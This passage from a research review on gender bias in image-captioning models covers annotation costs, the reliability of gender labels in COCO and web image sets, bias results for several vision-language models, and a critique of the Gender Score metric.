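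which comes to $2,360 in wages. Ten seconds is probably a little generous. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), workers received $0.20 for six judgements about images, at roughly $16 an hour, or about 7.5 seconds per judgement. Mechanical Turk's 20% fee raises the total to about $2,830. Even if each judgement took 20 seconds, the labels would cost less than $6,000.

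### Captions and object lists cost more

Five new captions for each of the 10,780 images with one clear crowd label would make 53,900 captions. At a minute each, they take about 900 hours. Published timings vary widely around that figure:

- Annotators for *Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2022) had 80 minutes to write 200 short captions, or 24 seconds each.
- A two-sentence description took 67 seconds on average in one project covered by the survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016).
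- For *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019), annotators described each image aloud and then transcribed what they had said, which took 144.7 seconds.

The total could therefore be anywhere from 360 to 2,170 hours. Even the lowest figure is above the estimate for the gender labels.

Scores that count objects also need a list of what each image contains. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) estimates the time COCO's own procedure took: 28.8 seconds per object to establish which categories are present, 14.4 seconds to mark where each object is and 79.2 seconds to outline it. COCO's training images have about 7.2 labelled objects each. If a new collection of 10,780 images were similar, the costs would be:

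| Annotation | Assumed time | Hours | Wages at $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender labels, three judgements for each of 28,315 people | 10 seconds per judgement | 236 | $2,360 |
| Five captions per image | 60 seconds per caption | 898 | $8,980 |
| List of object categories | 28.8 seconds per object | 620 | $6,200 |
| Positions and outlines of the objects | 93.6 seconds per object | 2,014 | $20,140 |

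The captions cost almost four times as much as the crowd labels, which Sabir and Padró single out as the costly part. A researcher who only wants to measure the gender gap needs no captions or object lists and could label a new collection of this size for about $2,400. Annotations for LIC would cost about $11,300, and those for DBAC, which also needs object labels, about $17,500. These sums are affordable for one collection. The scaling argument is right in the sense that repeating LIC's annotations for twenty domains would cost more than $225,000 before fees.

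Many researchers probably reuse COCO because annotating images takes so long. Chen and colleagues collected 616,435 captions for the training and validation images, which would take more than 10,000 hours at one minute per caption. Lin and colleagues report over 22 worker hours per 1,000 object outlines. At that rate, outlining the 2.5 million objects in the full collection would take about 55,000 hours.

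References also take more time to write as models produce longer descriptions. COCO's captions average 10.6 words, while the human descriptions in *TRINS* (2024), a collection of images that contain text, average 65.1. Annotators spent 2,079 hours on its 40,576 images, about three minutes each, and reviewers spent another 159 hours. At the annotators' rate, writing five such descriptions for each of 10,780 images would take about 2,800 hours.

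### What a new domain requires

Measuring bias in a new language requires new captions and new lists of gendered words, but the photographs, gender labels and object lists can be reused. For *STAIR Captions* (2017), workers wrote 820,310 Japanese captions for COCO's 164,062 images. New photographs require new gender labels, new object lists and, for any score with a human baseline, new captions. Judging strangers' gender and skin colour from photographs may also require a new ethics review, which would take time that the wage estimates don't include.

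Web images can reduce the cost of annotation because many already come with text. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, labelled people in Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with their alt text. They had no object outlines, so an automatic detector found the people and human checkers removed its mistakes. This left 18,889 of the 22,815 candidate images, showing 35,347 people. Three workers then judged each person's gender and five other attributes.

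This set of labels is larger than COCO's, covers a different domain, and came out only two years later. Garcia and colleagues used it to compute LIC, with the existing alt text as the human captions. LIC can therefore be computed in another domain without anyone writing new captions, although the human baseline is then whatever website owners wrote instead of five independent descriptions of each image.

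Machine labelling could remove much of the remaining cost. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that vision-language models agree almost perfectly with people about perceived binary gender, except on very small figures. But saving human effort can also introduce bias, as it did in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million photographs. A classifier suggested labels such as "man" or "woman", and people only confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes for the most specific labels that had passed. If the classifier suggested "man" but not "woman" for a photograph of soldiers, a woman in uniform might not get a box.

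For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco et al., 2021), annotators relabeled 100,000 of these images by hand and added missing boxes in 30,474 of them. The images with missing boxes were associated more strongly with women than with men.

### How reliable the crowd labels are

Zhao and colleagues' workers labelled 47.4% of the people male, 23.7% female and 26.6% "unsure" by majority vote, and reached no majority on 2.2%. About 63% of the workers were men, but this probably made little difference, since mixed-gender pairs of workers disagreed about as often as same-gender pairs (0.112 against 0.109 on the team's measure of disagreement).

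However, all three workers could agree on the wrong gender. They saw the whole photograph with a box around the person, so a motorcycle or a kitchen could have influenced them in the same way. A model that makes the same mistake would then be scored as correct.

Garcia and colleagues cropped each image to the person before asking about gender, so that the background wouldn't influence the answer. All three workers agreed on the gender of 92.5% of the people. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for gender but only 0.24 for skin tone. People can evidently agree on gender without seeing the background, at least in these web images. Gender is probably harder to judge in COCO's images, where workers called more than a quarter of the people "unsure", while at most 1.3% of the people in the web images ended up without a gender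 label.

Zhao and colleagues also gave each image a single label. This was the gender of the largest person, or "both" if someone of the other gender was more than half as large. This gave the 10,780 images with one clear gender. A further 3,410 are labeled "unsure", often because the person is hidden or seen from behind, as *BioPro* (2025) notes.

The share of "unsure" answers depends on the images and the instructions. In the relabelled Open Images photographs, annotators chose "unknown" for 179,612 of 454,331 people, or 40%. Schumann and colleagues included people whose faces were not clearly visible. They also told annotators to "avoid rigid definitions based on cultural stereotypes" and showed them examples such as women with short hair, instructions that add almost nothing to the cost of annotation.

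### How reliable the caption-derived labels are

Zhao and colleagues compared their crowd labels with 5,413 labels derived from captions using the "man" or "woman" rule from the 2017 study on bias amplification. Of the caption-derived labels, 66.3% matched the crowd labels, 1.4% contradicted them, and 32.3% were for images with no single reliable gender, for example because the person was too small or men and women appeared together.

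When the captions and the crowd workers each indicated a single gender for an image, they agreed 98% of the time. The larger problem is that a third of the caption-based labels assign one gender to images where the workers could not. The rule for deriving labels from captions also misses many usable images, giving the right label to only 3,591 of the 10,780 images with a clear crowd label.

Zhao and colleagues tried to improve the rule by searching for more words (such as "boy" and "lady"), excluding small figures and requiring several captions to mention the gender. These changes produced more correct labels and better accuracy, but every version remained inaccurate, incomplete or both. The high agreement in the COCO-GB check suggests that restricting the labels to images of one person also helps.

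### When annotators guess

Some of these errors come from annotators who specified a gender they could not see. Bhargava and Forsyth give several examples in *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*. One is a blurry photograph of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. The rider's gender is not visible, but three of the five captions say "man" and the other two say "person". In another, someone is cuddled in bed under a blanket, and most captions say "woman" or "girl". Aggarwal and Bhargava (2018), in *Fairness in AI Systems*, found other images where every annotator had written "man" although the person's gender was not visible.

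COCO's instructions did not discourage annotators from guessing the gender they expected in a given setting. Bhargava and Forsyth had the impression that annotators described people of unclear gender as men much more often than as women. They could not count these cases because nobody had separated the images in which gender is visible from those in which it is not.

Annotators who guess a person's gender don't always agree. For a photograph of a distant snowboarder, two captions use "woman", one uses "man", one uses "guy" and one uses "snowboarder". The 2017 rule drops this image because its captions contain both "man" and "woman", but it keeps the motorcycle image and labels it "man". The rule therefore removes guesses that conflict and keeps guesses that agree. A shared stereotype can easily lead all five annotators to the same guess, so the errors that remain tend to follow stereotypes,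 which is worse for a bias measurement than random error.

Annotators' guesses about gender affect the scores in two ways. If annotators guessed "man" for a motorcyclist whose gender isn't visible, the gender error rate counts a model's "man" as correct and "woman" as an error. Crowd labels solve this problem when workers answer "unsure". But bias amplification and LIC also use the human captions as a baseline. If those captions contain stereotyped guesses, the baseline is more biased and the model appears to add less bias than it does.

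Annotators also made mistakes when the gender was visible. Bhargava and Forsyth searched the 2017 training set for images in which every caption describes one person, and found 615 where the captions disagree about gender. They assumed that when four of the five captions agree, those four are usually right. On that assumption, one annotator called a woman a man in 77 images and a man a woman in 47. All five captions are feminine in 3,012 images and masculine in 5,058. Relative to those totals, women were almost three times as likely as men to get one wrong caption (2.6% against 0.9%).

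Annotators also used neutral words more often for men than for women. Among images with at least four captions that mentioned one gender and none that mentioned the other, the fifth caption was neutral for 39% of the men and 31% of the women. Annotators apparently found it more natural to call a man a "person" or a "skateboarder" than a woman. Counting gendered words in the human captions will therefore undercount men slightly more than women.

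### How many men for each woman

Sabir and Padró put COCO's imbalance at three men for every woman. Other figures are lower, and they vary with the method of labelling:

| Images | Type of label | Men for each woman |
|---|---|---|
| COCO validation set, people | Crowd labels | 2.0 |
| COCO validation set, images | Crowd labels | 2.3 |
| COCO 2017 training set, images | Caption-derived, any gendered caption | 2.6 |
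| COCO 2017 training set, images of one person | Caption-derived, all five captions gendered | 1.7 |
| Google Conceptual Captions, people | Crowd labels | 1.8 |
| Open Images, relabelled people | Hand labels | 1.7 |

The two caption-derived ratios for COCO differ in the direction expected from the annotators' habits. A rule that accepts any gendered caption includes guesses of "man" for unclear figures, which raises the ratio. A rule that requires five gendered captions excludes more men than women, because annotators more often describe men with a neutral word. The two rules also cover different images, so these habits may not explain the whole difference.

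The ratio of men to women is slightly less balanced in COCO than in the web images. Garcia and colleagues conclude the opposite because the percentages of men and women differ by 28.5 points in the web images and by 23.7 points in COCO. But COCO's total includes the 26.6% of people marked "unsure", which lowers the percentages of both men and women and narrows the difference between them. Either way, using the web images instead of COCO doesn't remove the imbalance.

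### How quickly the data runs out

The 2017 edition of COCO has 118,287 training images. In *Balancing the Picture*, Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023) derived gender labels from their captions with a longer word list. They labelled 30,541 images male and 11,781 female, and left 75,965, or 64.2%, undefined. Many of the undefined images show food, animals or empty rooms. In the 2014 validation set, Aggarwal and Bhargava found no word for a person in any caption of 21,453 images, 53% of the total. If the training set is similar, roughly a quarter of the images with people lack a usable label.

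Stricter requirements remove far more images. Aggarwal and Bhargava kept only images whose captions all use the same gendered word, which left 2,036 of the 19,051 validation images with people. In the crowd-labelled subset, about 3,300 of the 10,780 images show women, so a test set with equal numbers of men and women can have at most about 6,600 images. Xiang and colleagues also required one person per image and set some images aside as examples for the models, which left 1,065 images of each gender for testing.

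The second source of captioning images was Densely Captioned Images, a collection of 7,805 photographs with long human descriptions. Only 371 showed a single person with a clear gender, and the balanced test set had 119 images of each gender. At that size, one wrong caption changes the gender gap by 0.84 percentage points. The largest gap among the six models tested without examples was 1.68 points, or two captions.

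Combining gender with skin colour leaves even fewer images. Zhao and colleagues found that 226 of the 15,762 crowd-labelled images, or 1.4%, showed darker-skinned women. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 1,000 such images would have to label about 70,000 images with clearly visible people. The gender judgements alone would take more than 1,000 hours, and the researcher would have to start with about 180,000 photographs, more than the captioned collection contains. Even the cheapest of COCO's annotations therefore becomes expensive for rare groups, unless the researcher looks for images of those groups from the start.

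## What COCO results say about newer models and other images

COCO's annotations already exist, so the easiest way to check a new captioning model is to test it on COCO and assume the result holds for other photographs. Xiang and colleagues test this assumption most directly, by giving the same six models three tasks: captioning COCO images, captioning Densely Captioned Images (DCI), and choosing pronouns for people at work. The models, all publicly downloadable, are Qwen-VL, MiniCPM-o 2.6, Idefics3, Phi-3.5-vision, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL.

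Xiang and colleagues used an easy COCO test set. They started from the crowd-labelled subset and kept an image only if it showed one person, its human captions indicated a single gender, and that gender matched the crowd label. About 4,000 of the 10,780 images passed. DCI has no crowd labels, so they took the gender from each image's two human captions and dropped the image if the captions disagreed. The balanced test sets have 1,065 images of each gender from COCO and 119 of each from DCI. For both sets, they used the instruction "Describe the image in one sentence" and counted captions with no gendered word as correct.

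The pronoun task uses VisoGender, a set of photographs of people in 23 occupations. The model receives a photograph and the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and Xiang and colleagues check whether it gives a higher probability to "his" or "her" as the next word. The task compares only these two pronouns, so the model can't avoid gender as it could in a caption. In one version (138 images), the pronoun comes before an object, such as the doctor's stethoscope. In the other (256 images), it comes before a second person, such as the doctor's patient.

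A negative gender gap means that a model makes more errors on women. With no examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" setting), the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | COCO captions | DCI captions | Pronoun, with object | Pronoun, with second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | 0.84 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | 0.84 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.68 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
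| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.09 | 0.00 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | −0.84 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

### Near-zero gaps on COCO

All six COCO gaps lie between −1.69 and 0.19 points. The ordinary model that Hendricks and colleagues tested in 2018 had a gap of −29.9. The gap is probably much smaller in newer models, but these results aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 test set leaves out images whose captions and crowd labels disagree, probably including the one of the woman with cropped hair bent over an engine.

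Together, the six models made 12 errors on men and 40 on women. Idefics3 made 19 of the errors on women and Qwen-VL made 11, while each made only one error on men. If errors were equally likely for either gender, a split as uneven as Qwen-VL's would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time, and one as uneven as Idefics3's about once in 25,000 times. These two models therefore have a small bias on COCO. For each of the other four, the error counts for men and women differ by at most two.

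Only 21% of Phi-3.5's captions contained a gendered word, so its near-zero gap is less meaningful than it seems. The gap also leaves out a larger difference in some models, which used gendered words more often for women than for men. Idefics3 used one for 82% of the women and 65% of the men, and Qwen3-VL for 83% and 72%. COCO's annotators also used "person" more often for men than for women.

### Captions and pronouns

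MiniCPM looks unbiased on COCO, with five errors on men and six on women. In the two-person pronoun task, it made 60 errors in the 130 cases where "her" was correct and one error in the 126 cases where "his" was correct. Phi-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 8 errors where "her" was correct and 53 where "his" was. Each model made 61 errors in total, and their COCO gaps are identical, so COCO scores alone could not have distinguished them.

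The large contrast has more than one possible cause. VisoGender's photographs show people in their occupations, while COCO's show everyday scenes. The pronoun prompt also names the occupation, so a model can pick "his" after "doctor" based on language patterns, relying little on the person's appearance. The prompt also requires one of two pronouns, even from a model that would write "person" in a caption. The results therefore don't show that MiniCPM would describe nearly half of female professionals as men in its captions.

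Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) remove the first of these complications in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* by asking two questions about the same images. They generated pictures of people at work whose gender isn't visible, and asked four open models to describe what the person was doing or to guess whether the person was male or female. For hairdressers, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 never used a gendered word in their descriptions, but guessed "male" for 88% to 92% of the images. LLaVA-1.6 described 27% of the hairdressers as women and 8% as men, but guessed "male" for 97%, so changing only the question reversed the direction of the gender skew.

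So a small gap in captions does not imply a small gap when a model must choose a gender. For readers interested only in captions, the comparison between COCO and DCI is more relevant.

### COCO and DCI

Xiang and colleagues report that three of the six models, Qwen-VL, MiniCPM and Qwen3-VL, reverse direction between COCO and DCI. They conclude that diagnosing a model's bias from one dataset risks overgeneralizing. The warning is reasonable, but these reversals are weak evidence for it. One DCI image is worth 0.84 points, so every DCI gap comes from a difference of two images at most:

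| Model | COCO errors, men / women (1,065 each) | DCI errors, men / women (119 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 1 / 11 | 4 / 3 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 1 |
| Idefics3 | 1 / 19 | 0 / 2 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 3 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

For all three models said to reverse, the direction on DCI depends on a single image. MiniCPM and Qwen3-VL don't have a clear direction on COCO either, so there is nothing to reverse. Qwen-VL does have one, since only one of its twelve errors on COCO was on men. On DCI it made four errors on men and three on women, which doesn't establish a bias against men but does suggest that its COCO pattern doesn't carry over.

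The DCI gaps are also unstable. When Xiang and colleagues added two, four, six or eight randomly chosen example captions to the prompt, Qwen-VL's average gap was 0.67, −0.17, −2.02 and 1.01, respectively. Qwen3-VL's gap became slightly positive in all four cases, the same direction as on COCO. MiniCPM's gap stayed positive but still amounted to about one photograph.

Like the reversals, the consistent result for Idefics3 is not established. Its gaps on the two collections are almost identical (−1.69 and −1.68), but the second is based on only two photographs of women.

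The gender mention rate gives firmer evidence of a difference between the collections, since it is calculated from every caption and not just the few errors. InternVL3.5 used a gendered word in 55% of its COCO captions and 18% of its DCI captions. The rate was also lower on DCI for Idefics3 (32%, against 73% on COCO), Qwen3-VL (48% against 77%) and MiniCPM (63% against 91%). A researcher who measured only COCO would have overestimated how often these models mention a person's gender in other photographs.

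The tendency to name women's gender more often also appeared on DCI, at least for two models. Idefics3 used a gendered word for 45% of the women and 18% of the men, and Qwen3-VL did so for 60% of the women and 36% of the men. These differences amount to 32 and 28 photographs, too many to depend on one or two unusual images.

### Example captions in the prompt

A COCO score also depends on the prompt. Users often include a few worked examples to show a model what kind of output they want, a practice called in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues gave the models up to eight photographs with human captions, each containing a gendered word, and varied the gender of the people shown. They repeated each selection five times with different examples. Phi-3.5's average results on COCO with eight examples were:

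| Examples | Error on men (%) | Error on women (%) | Gender gap | CLIPScore | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 33.13 | 18.86 |
| Men only | 0.38 | 2.25 | −1.88 | 32.00 | 35.77 |
| Women only | 2.93 | 0.79 | 2.14 | 31.73 | 36.41 |
| Equal numbers | 0.88 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 32.02 | 36.50 |

Examples of one gender mainly raise the error rate on the other. They also make Phi-3.5 name a gender in about 90% of its captions instead of 21%, which leads to errors that neutral captions had avoided. This explains why even balanced examples widened the gap compared with no examples.

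Neither quality score reflects the shift. CLIPScore measures how well CLIP matches a caption to its image (and has biases of its own), while BLEU-4 measures overlap with the human captions. Switching from men-only to women-only examples changed the gender gap by 4 points, but CLIPScore by only 0.27 and BLEU-4 by only 0.64. BLEU-4 almost doubled when examples were first added, but that was because Phi-3.5's captions shrank from 21 words to about 10, the usual length in COCO.

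The size of the effect varies greatly between models and tasks. Phi-3.5's gap on DCI averaged −5.55 with eight examples of men and 9.08 with eight of women, a difference of about 17 photographs. Qwen3-VL is one of the newest models in the study, and its COCO gap stayed between 0.19 and 0.30 whether the examples showed men, women or both. Xiang and colleagues also had three of the models answer questions about photographs. The answers didn't require a gendered word, and the gender of the examples made almost no difference.

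Pronouns were much more sensitive to the examples in the prompt. MiniCPM's gap of −45.36 on the two-person task shrank to −2.46 after two examples of men and became 37.12 after two examples chosen at random. The contrast between tasks therefore holds for the zero-shot prompt, but −45.36 is a poor estimate of MiniCPM's pronoun use in general.

COCO's imbalance can enter a model's captions through the examples it is given, even if the model never trained on COCO. Some systems pick the examples that most resemble the new image. Xiang and colleagues tested two such methods on a pool of COCO images with twice as many men as women. With eight examples, Phi-3.5's gap was −2.25 with one method and −2.35 with the other, slightly worse than with examples of men only. A pool with equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps to −1.50 and −1.31.

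The example photographs affect the results, as do their captions. Xiang and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated images and left the captions unchanged. Among captions that named a gender, Phi-3.5's gap with eight examples of women fell from 2.53 to as little as 1.63 points. Most changes for the other models were under half a point.

### COCO in the training data

COCO is so widely used that many models have probably trained on it. A model that trained on a photograph and its human captions may reproduce the gender word from those captions, which would make its error rate lower on COCO than on new photographs. Using the crowd labels does little to avoid this problem, because they cover COCO's 2014 validation images, and the 2017 edition moved 35,504 of those 40,504 images into its training set.

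*Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024) reports significant contamination for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny on COCO's validation captions, meaning that test material was present in the training data. On that set, the commercial models were generally more contaminated than the open ones. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) searches three widely used training sets, including COCO Captions, for images from three popular benchmarks. In the worst case, 84.46% of a benchmark's images had a match. The search compared images by similarity, so some matches may be different photographs of similar scenes.

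Qwen-VL has very likely learned from COCO captions, judging from Xiang and colleagues' results. Given no examples, it described DCI images in 10.3 words on average, close to the 10.6 of COCO's human captions, while the other five models used between 15 and 32. With two random examples, its BLEU-4 score on COCO was 47, and none of the others averaged much above 40 even with eight. It still made eleven errors on women and one on men, so exposure to COCO captions doesn't guarantee a good score.

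Memory could explain part of the near-zero gaps, but the DCI results are too sparse to show how much. Five of the six models had a higher overall error rate on DCI than on COCO, while Idefics3 had a slightly lower one. This pattern could also arise if the DCI photographs are harder.

### Other languages and kinds of photograph

The clearest captioning evidence from another language and another kind of photograph comes from a small study. In *Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning*, Villalba-Osés, Muñoz-García and Consuegra-Ayala (2025) asked three commercial systems to write Spanish descriptions of 25 men and 25 women in fashion photographs. People read the gender from each description. A translated word list would not have been enough, because the Spanish word for "person", *persona*, is grammatically feminine even when it refers to a man.

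Each system described every photograph twice, and a description that named a gender took priority over a neutral one:

| System | Correct gender | Wrong gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44 | 1 | 5 |
| Grok | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Copilot | 22 | 3 | 25 |

The Copilot row is not comparable with the others. Copilot always gave neutral descriptions of "the person", so Villalba-Osés and colleagues asked it to describe "the man or woman" instead. GPT-4o made one error, on a woman, and Copilot made three, all on men. These are too few to establish a bias in either direction.

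GPT-4o and Grok each gave gender-neutral captions for only two of the 43 photographs in which the person's appearance matched the stereotype for their gender, and for three of the four in which it contradicted the stereotype. Four photographs are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that these systems are less likely to name a gender when a person's clothes and hair don't fit the stereotype. A test set made up mostly of conventional-looking people would not reveal this difference.

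For other languages, the broader evidence concerns image-text matching, not captioning. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) compares three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. All three had a stronger gender bias than their English-only baselines, and the bias increased in languages with extensive grammatical gender. In one of them, NLLB-CLIP, an encoder shared by all the languages carried English stereotypes into gender-neutral ones. Captions in those languages may have similar problems, but a matching model doesn't write captions, so these results can't give a gender error rate.

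The newest models in these studies are InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, both from 2025 and tested in versions with about 8 billion parameters. *BioPro*, from December 2025, tests the older LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, again on COCO. None of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026 or measures gender bias in captions of news photographs or art.

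## The Gender Score: estimating bias from pretrained models' associations

Sabir and Padró's Gender Score uses pretrained models to estimate whether the objects in a photograph are more strongly associated with "man" or "woman". Its formula includes no gender labels or human captions. For the photograph of the woman in the garage, the score depends on whether "a man repairing a motorcycle" is closer to "motorcycle" than "a woman repairing a motorcycle" is.

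### Cosine similarity between objects and gender words

The simplest version of the idea compares single words. A researcher takes the embeddings of an object's name and of "man" and "woman", and computes the cosine similarity $s$ between the object and each gender word. Sabir and Padró call this a "Cosine Distance", although a higher value means that the words are closer together. The ratio towards men is

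$$\text{ratio}(o) = \frac{s(o, \text{man})}{s(o, \text{man}) + s(o, \text{woman})}$$

The Gender Score is the co-occurrence ratio with similarities in place of counts. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, gives "bicycle" a similarity of 0.31 with "man" and 0.27 with "woman", so the ratio for "man" is 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.27) = 0.53.

Sabir and Padró calculated average ratios for the COCO training captions with seven embedding models. The averages ranged from 0.48 with word2vec, a slight lean towards women, to 0.59 with SimCSE. The captions were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the embedding models. Sentence-BERT, the encoder that the Gender Score uses, gave 0.54.

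One of the seven was a version of GloVe whose developers had tried to remove its gender associations. Its average ratio was 0.50, the same as for ordinary GloVe. Sabir and Padró infer that not all objects have a strong gender bias. That is surely true, but an average of 0.50 is weak evidence for it. Opposite associations cancel out, so the average could be 0.50 even if no object were neutral. With ordinary GloVe, for example, the objects and activities most often linked to "woman" in COCO include "lipstick", "dishwasher" and "bathtub", and those linked to "man" include "cowboy" and "ballplayer".

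### From similarity to the Gender Score

The full score compares an object with a whole caption. It takes four steps:

1. Three image classifiers name the objects in the photograph. They are CLIP, a network called ResNet-152 and an object detector called Faster R-CNN. Each contributes up to three objects, not counting "person", and any object with a confidence below 0.2 is dropped.
2. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reads the caption without the photograph. The average probability that it gives to the caption's words is the starting probability.
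3. Sentence-BERT turns the caption and the object's name into embeddings, and their cosine similarity measures how closely they are related.
4. A formula called belief revision raises the starting probability by an amount that depends on the similarity.

Let $y$ be a caption with a gender word in it and $o$ an object in the photograph. $P(g)$ is GPT-2's starting probability for the caption, $P(c)$ is the classifier's confidence in the object, and $\text{sim}(y,o)$ is the cosine similarity. The revised probability is

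$$P(g \mid c) = P(g)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \left[\frac{1-\text{sim}(y,o)}{1+\text{sim}(y,o)}\right]^{1-P(c)}$$

Since $P(g)$ is less than 1, a smaller exponent $\alpha$ makes $P(g \mid c)$ larger. When the caption and the object are unrelated, their similarity is 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, so $P(g \mid c)$ equals $P(g)$. As the similarity approaches 1, $\alpha$ approaches 0 and $P(g \mid c)$ approaches 1. The Gender Score for men is the average of $P(g \mid c)$ over all captions with a masculine word, and the score for women is the average over those with a feminine word.

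Suppose the starting probability is 0.10 for both "a man riding a motorcycle" and "a woman riding a motorcycle", and a classifier has found a motorcycle with a confidence of 0.6. If the caption with "man" has a similarity of 0.4 to "motorcycle",

$$\alpha = \left[\frac{0.6}{1.4}\right]^{0.4} \approx 0.71, \qquad 0.10^{0.71} \approx 0.19$$

If the caption with "woman" has a similarity of 0.3, $\alpha$ is about 0.78 and the score is about 0.17. The ratio towards men is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.17), or about 0.54 using the unrounded scores.

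GPT-2 can produce the same ratio even when the object doesn't favor either gender. Suppose both captions have a similarity of 0.4, but GPT-2 gives the one with "woman" an initial probability of 0.08 instead of 0.10. The revised probabilities are then 0.19 and 0.17, and the ratio is again 0.54. The ratio alone therefore can't distinguish an association between motorcycles and men from a general preference for sentences about men.

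The starting probability also largely determines how high a score is. In one of Sabir and Padró's examples, a caption about a man with an umbrella has a similarity of 0.20 to "umbrella" and a score of 0.12. A caption about a man surfing has a lower similarity to its object, "paddle" (0.16), but a much higher score of 0.33. Whatever the classifiers' confidence, the formula can give these scores only if GPT-2 assigned the umbrella caption a starting probability of 0.12 or less and the surfing caption 0.21 or more. It makes sense to compare the scores for "man" and "woman" in the same caption, but differences in score between captions mostly reflect how probable each sentence is under GPT-2.

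### Origins of the formula

The formula comes from a psychology paper, *Probability from similarity* (Blok, Medin and Osherson, 2003), which aimed to predict how much a fact about one thing should raise the probability of the same fact about another. For example, if hogs have trichromatic vision, pigs almost certainly have it too, because they are so similar.

Blok and colleagues tested the formula on students' opinions about universities. Eighteen students estimated how likely it was that most graduates of one university would earn more than $50,000 in their first job, given that this was true of another university. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the average answers to 20 such questions. The researchers nevertheless call their formulas "tentative and preliminary".

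Some features of the original method don't carry over well to gender in captions. Blok and colleagues require the things compared to be of the same kind, such as foxes and wolves, whereas the Gender Score compares a sentence with an object. They also use separate formulas for evidence that lowers the probability and evidence that doesn't. The Gender Score uses only the formula for evidence that doesn't, so when the similarity is positive, a motorcycle can never lower the probability of "woman", only raise it by less than it raises the probability of "man".

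The third problem concerns $P(c)$. In the original, its counterpart is the probability of the known fact before anyone learned it, and a surprising fact has more effect than an expected one. Sabir and Padró include $P(c)$ for a similar reason, since very common objects may appear with either gender and so provide little information. But a classifier's confidence measures how likely the object is to be in the image, not how common it is. As a result, an object has more influence when the classifier is less confident that it is there. With a starting probability of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.4, a motorcycle detected with a confidence of 0.95 gives a score of 0.11, while one detected with a confidence of 0.30 gives 0.28.

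An earlier paper, *Belief Revision based Caption Re-ranker with Visual Semantic Information* (Sabir, Moreno-Noguer and colleagues, 2022), was closer to the original on this point. It used the formula to choose the best of up to 20 candidate captions for an image. When it used a single object, it based $P(c)$ on how often the object's name occurs in film subtitles. The gains in caption quality were small. For one of the two captioning models, CIDEr, which measures overlap with COCO's human captions, rose from 1.247 to 1.250 at best. Choosing a good caption is also a different task from measuring gender bias, so these results do little to validate the Gender Score.

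### Guessing a hidden gender word

Sabir and Padró also use the formula to guess a missing gender word. They hide the gender word in a generated caption, as in "a ___ riding a wave on top of a surfboard", then fill the blank with "man" and with "woman". Their guess is the word that gives the sentence the higher revised probability. Counting the guesses over a test set gives another ratio towards men.

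For the surfing caption, the scores are 0.33 for "man" and 0.30 for "woman", so the guess is "man". For someone holding an umbrella in the rain, the scores are 0.12 and 0.13, so the guess is "woman". For someone hitting a tennis ball, both scores are 0.45, although the similarities were 0.44 for "man" and 0.46 for "woman". Sabir and Padró present the equal scores as a sign that their method corrects for unwanted bias.

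This version ignores the gender word that the captioning model chose. If the model wrote "a woman riding a wave" for a photograph of a man, the masked sentence, and therefore the guess, would be the same as if it had written "man". LIC also predicts gender from masked captions, but it compares each prediction with a crowd label. The masked Gender Score has no such label, so it measures only how often the guess is "man".

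### Results for seven captioning models

Sabir and Padró tested seven captioning models, the newest of which was BLIP-2 from 2023, on COCO's standard test split of 5,000 images. All the figures below are ratios towards men. The last two columns are baselines in which GPT-2 or BERT, another language model, fills in the hidden gender word from the rest of the caption, without objects from the image:

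| Captioning model | Cosine similarity | Gender Score | Counting gender words | Masked Gender Score | GPT-2, text only | BERT, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| AoANet | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| VilBERT | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Oscar | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BLIP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
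| TraCLIPS-Reward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The average Gender Score is almost the same for men and women in every model. Sabir and Padró say their score "balances the bias" of direct cosine similarity, mainly because most objects have no strong association with either gender. But the formula would produce ratios near 0.50 even if the objects had strong associations, as long as the similarities were low.

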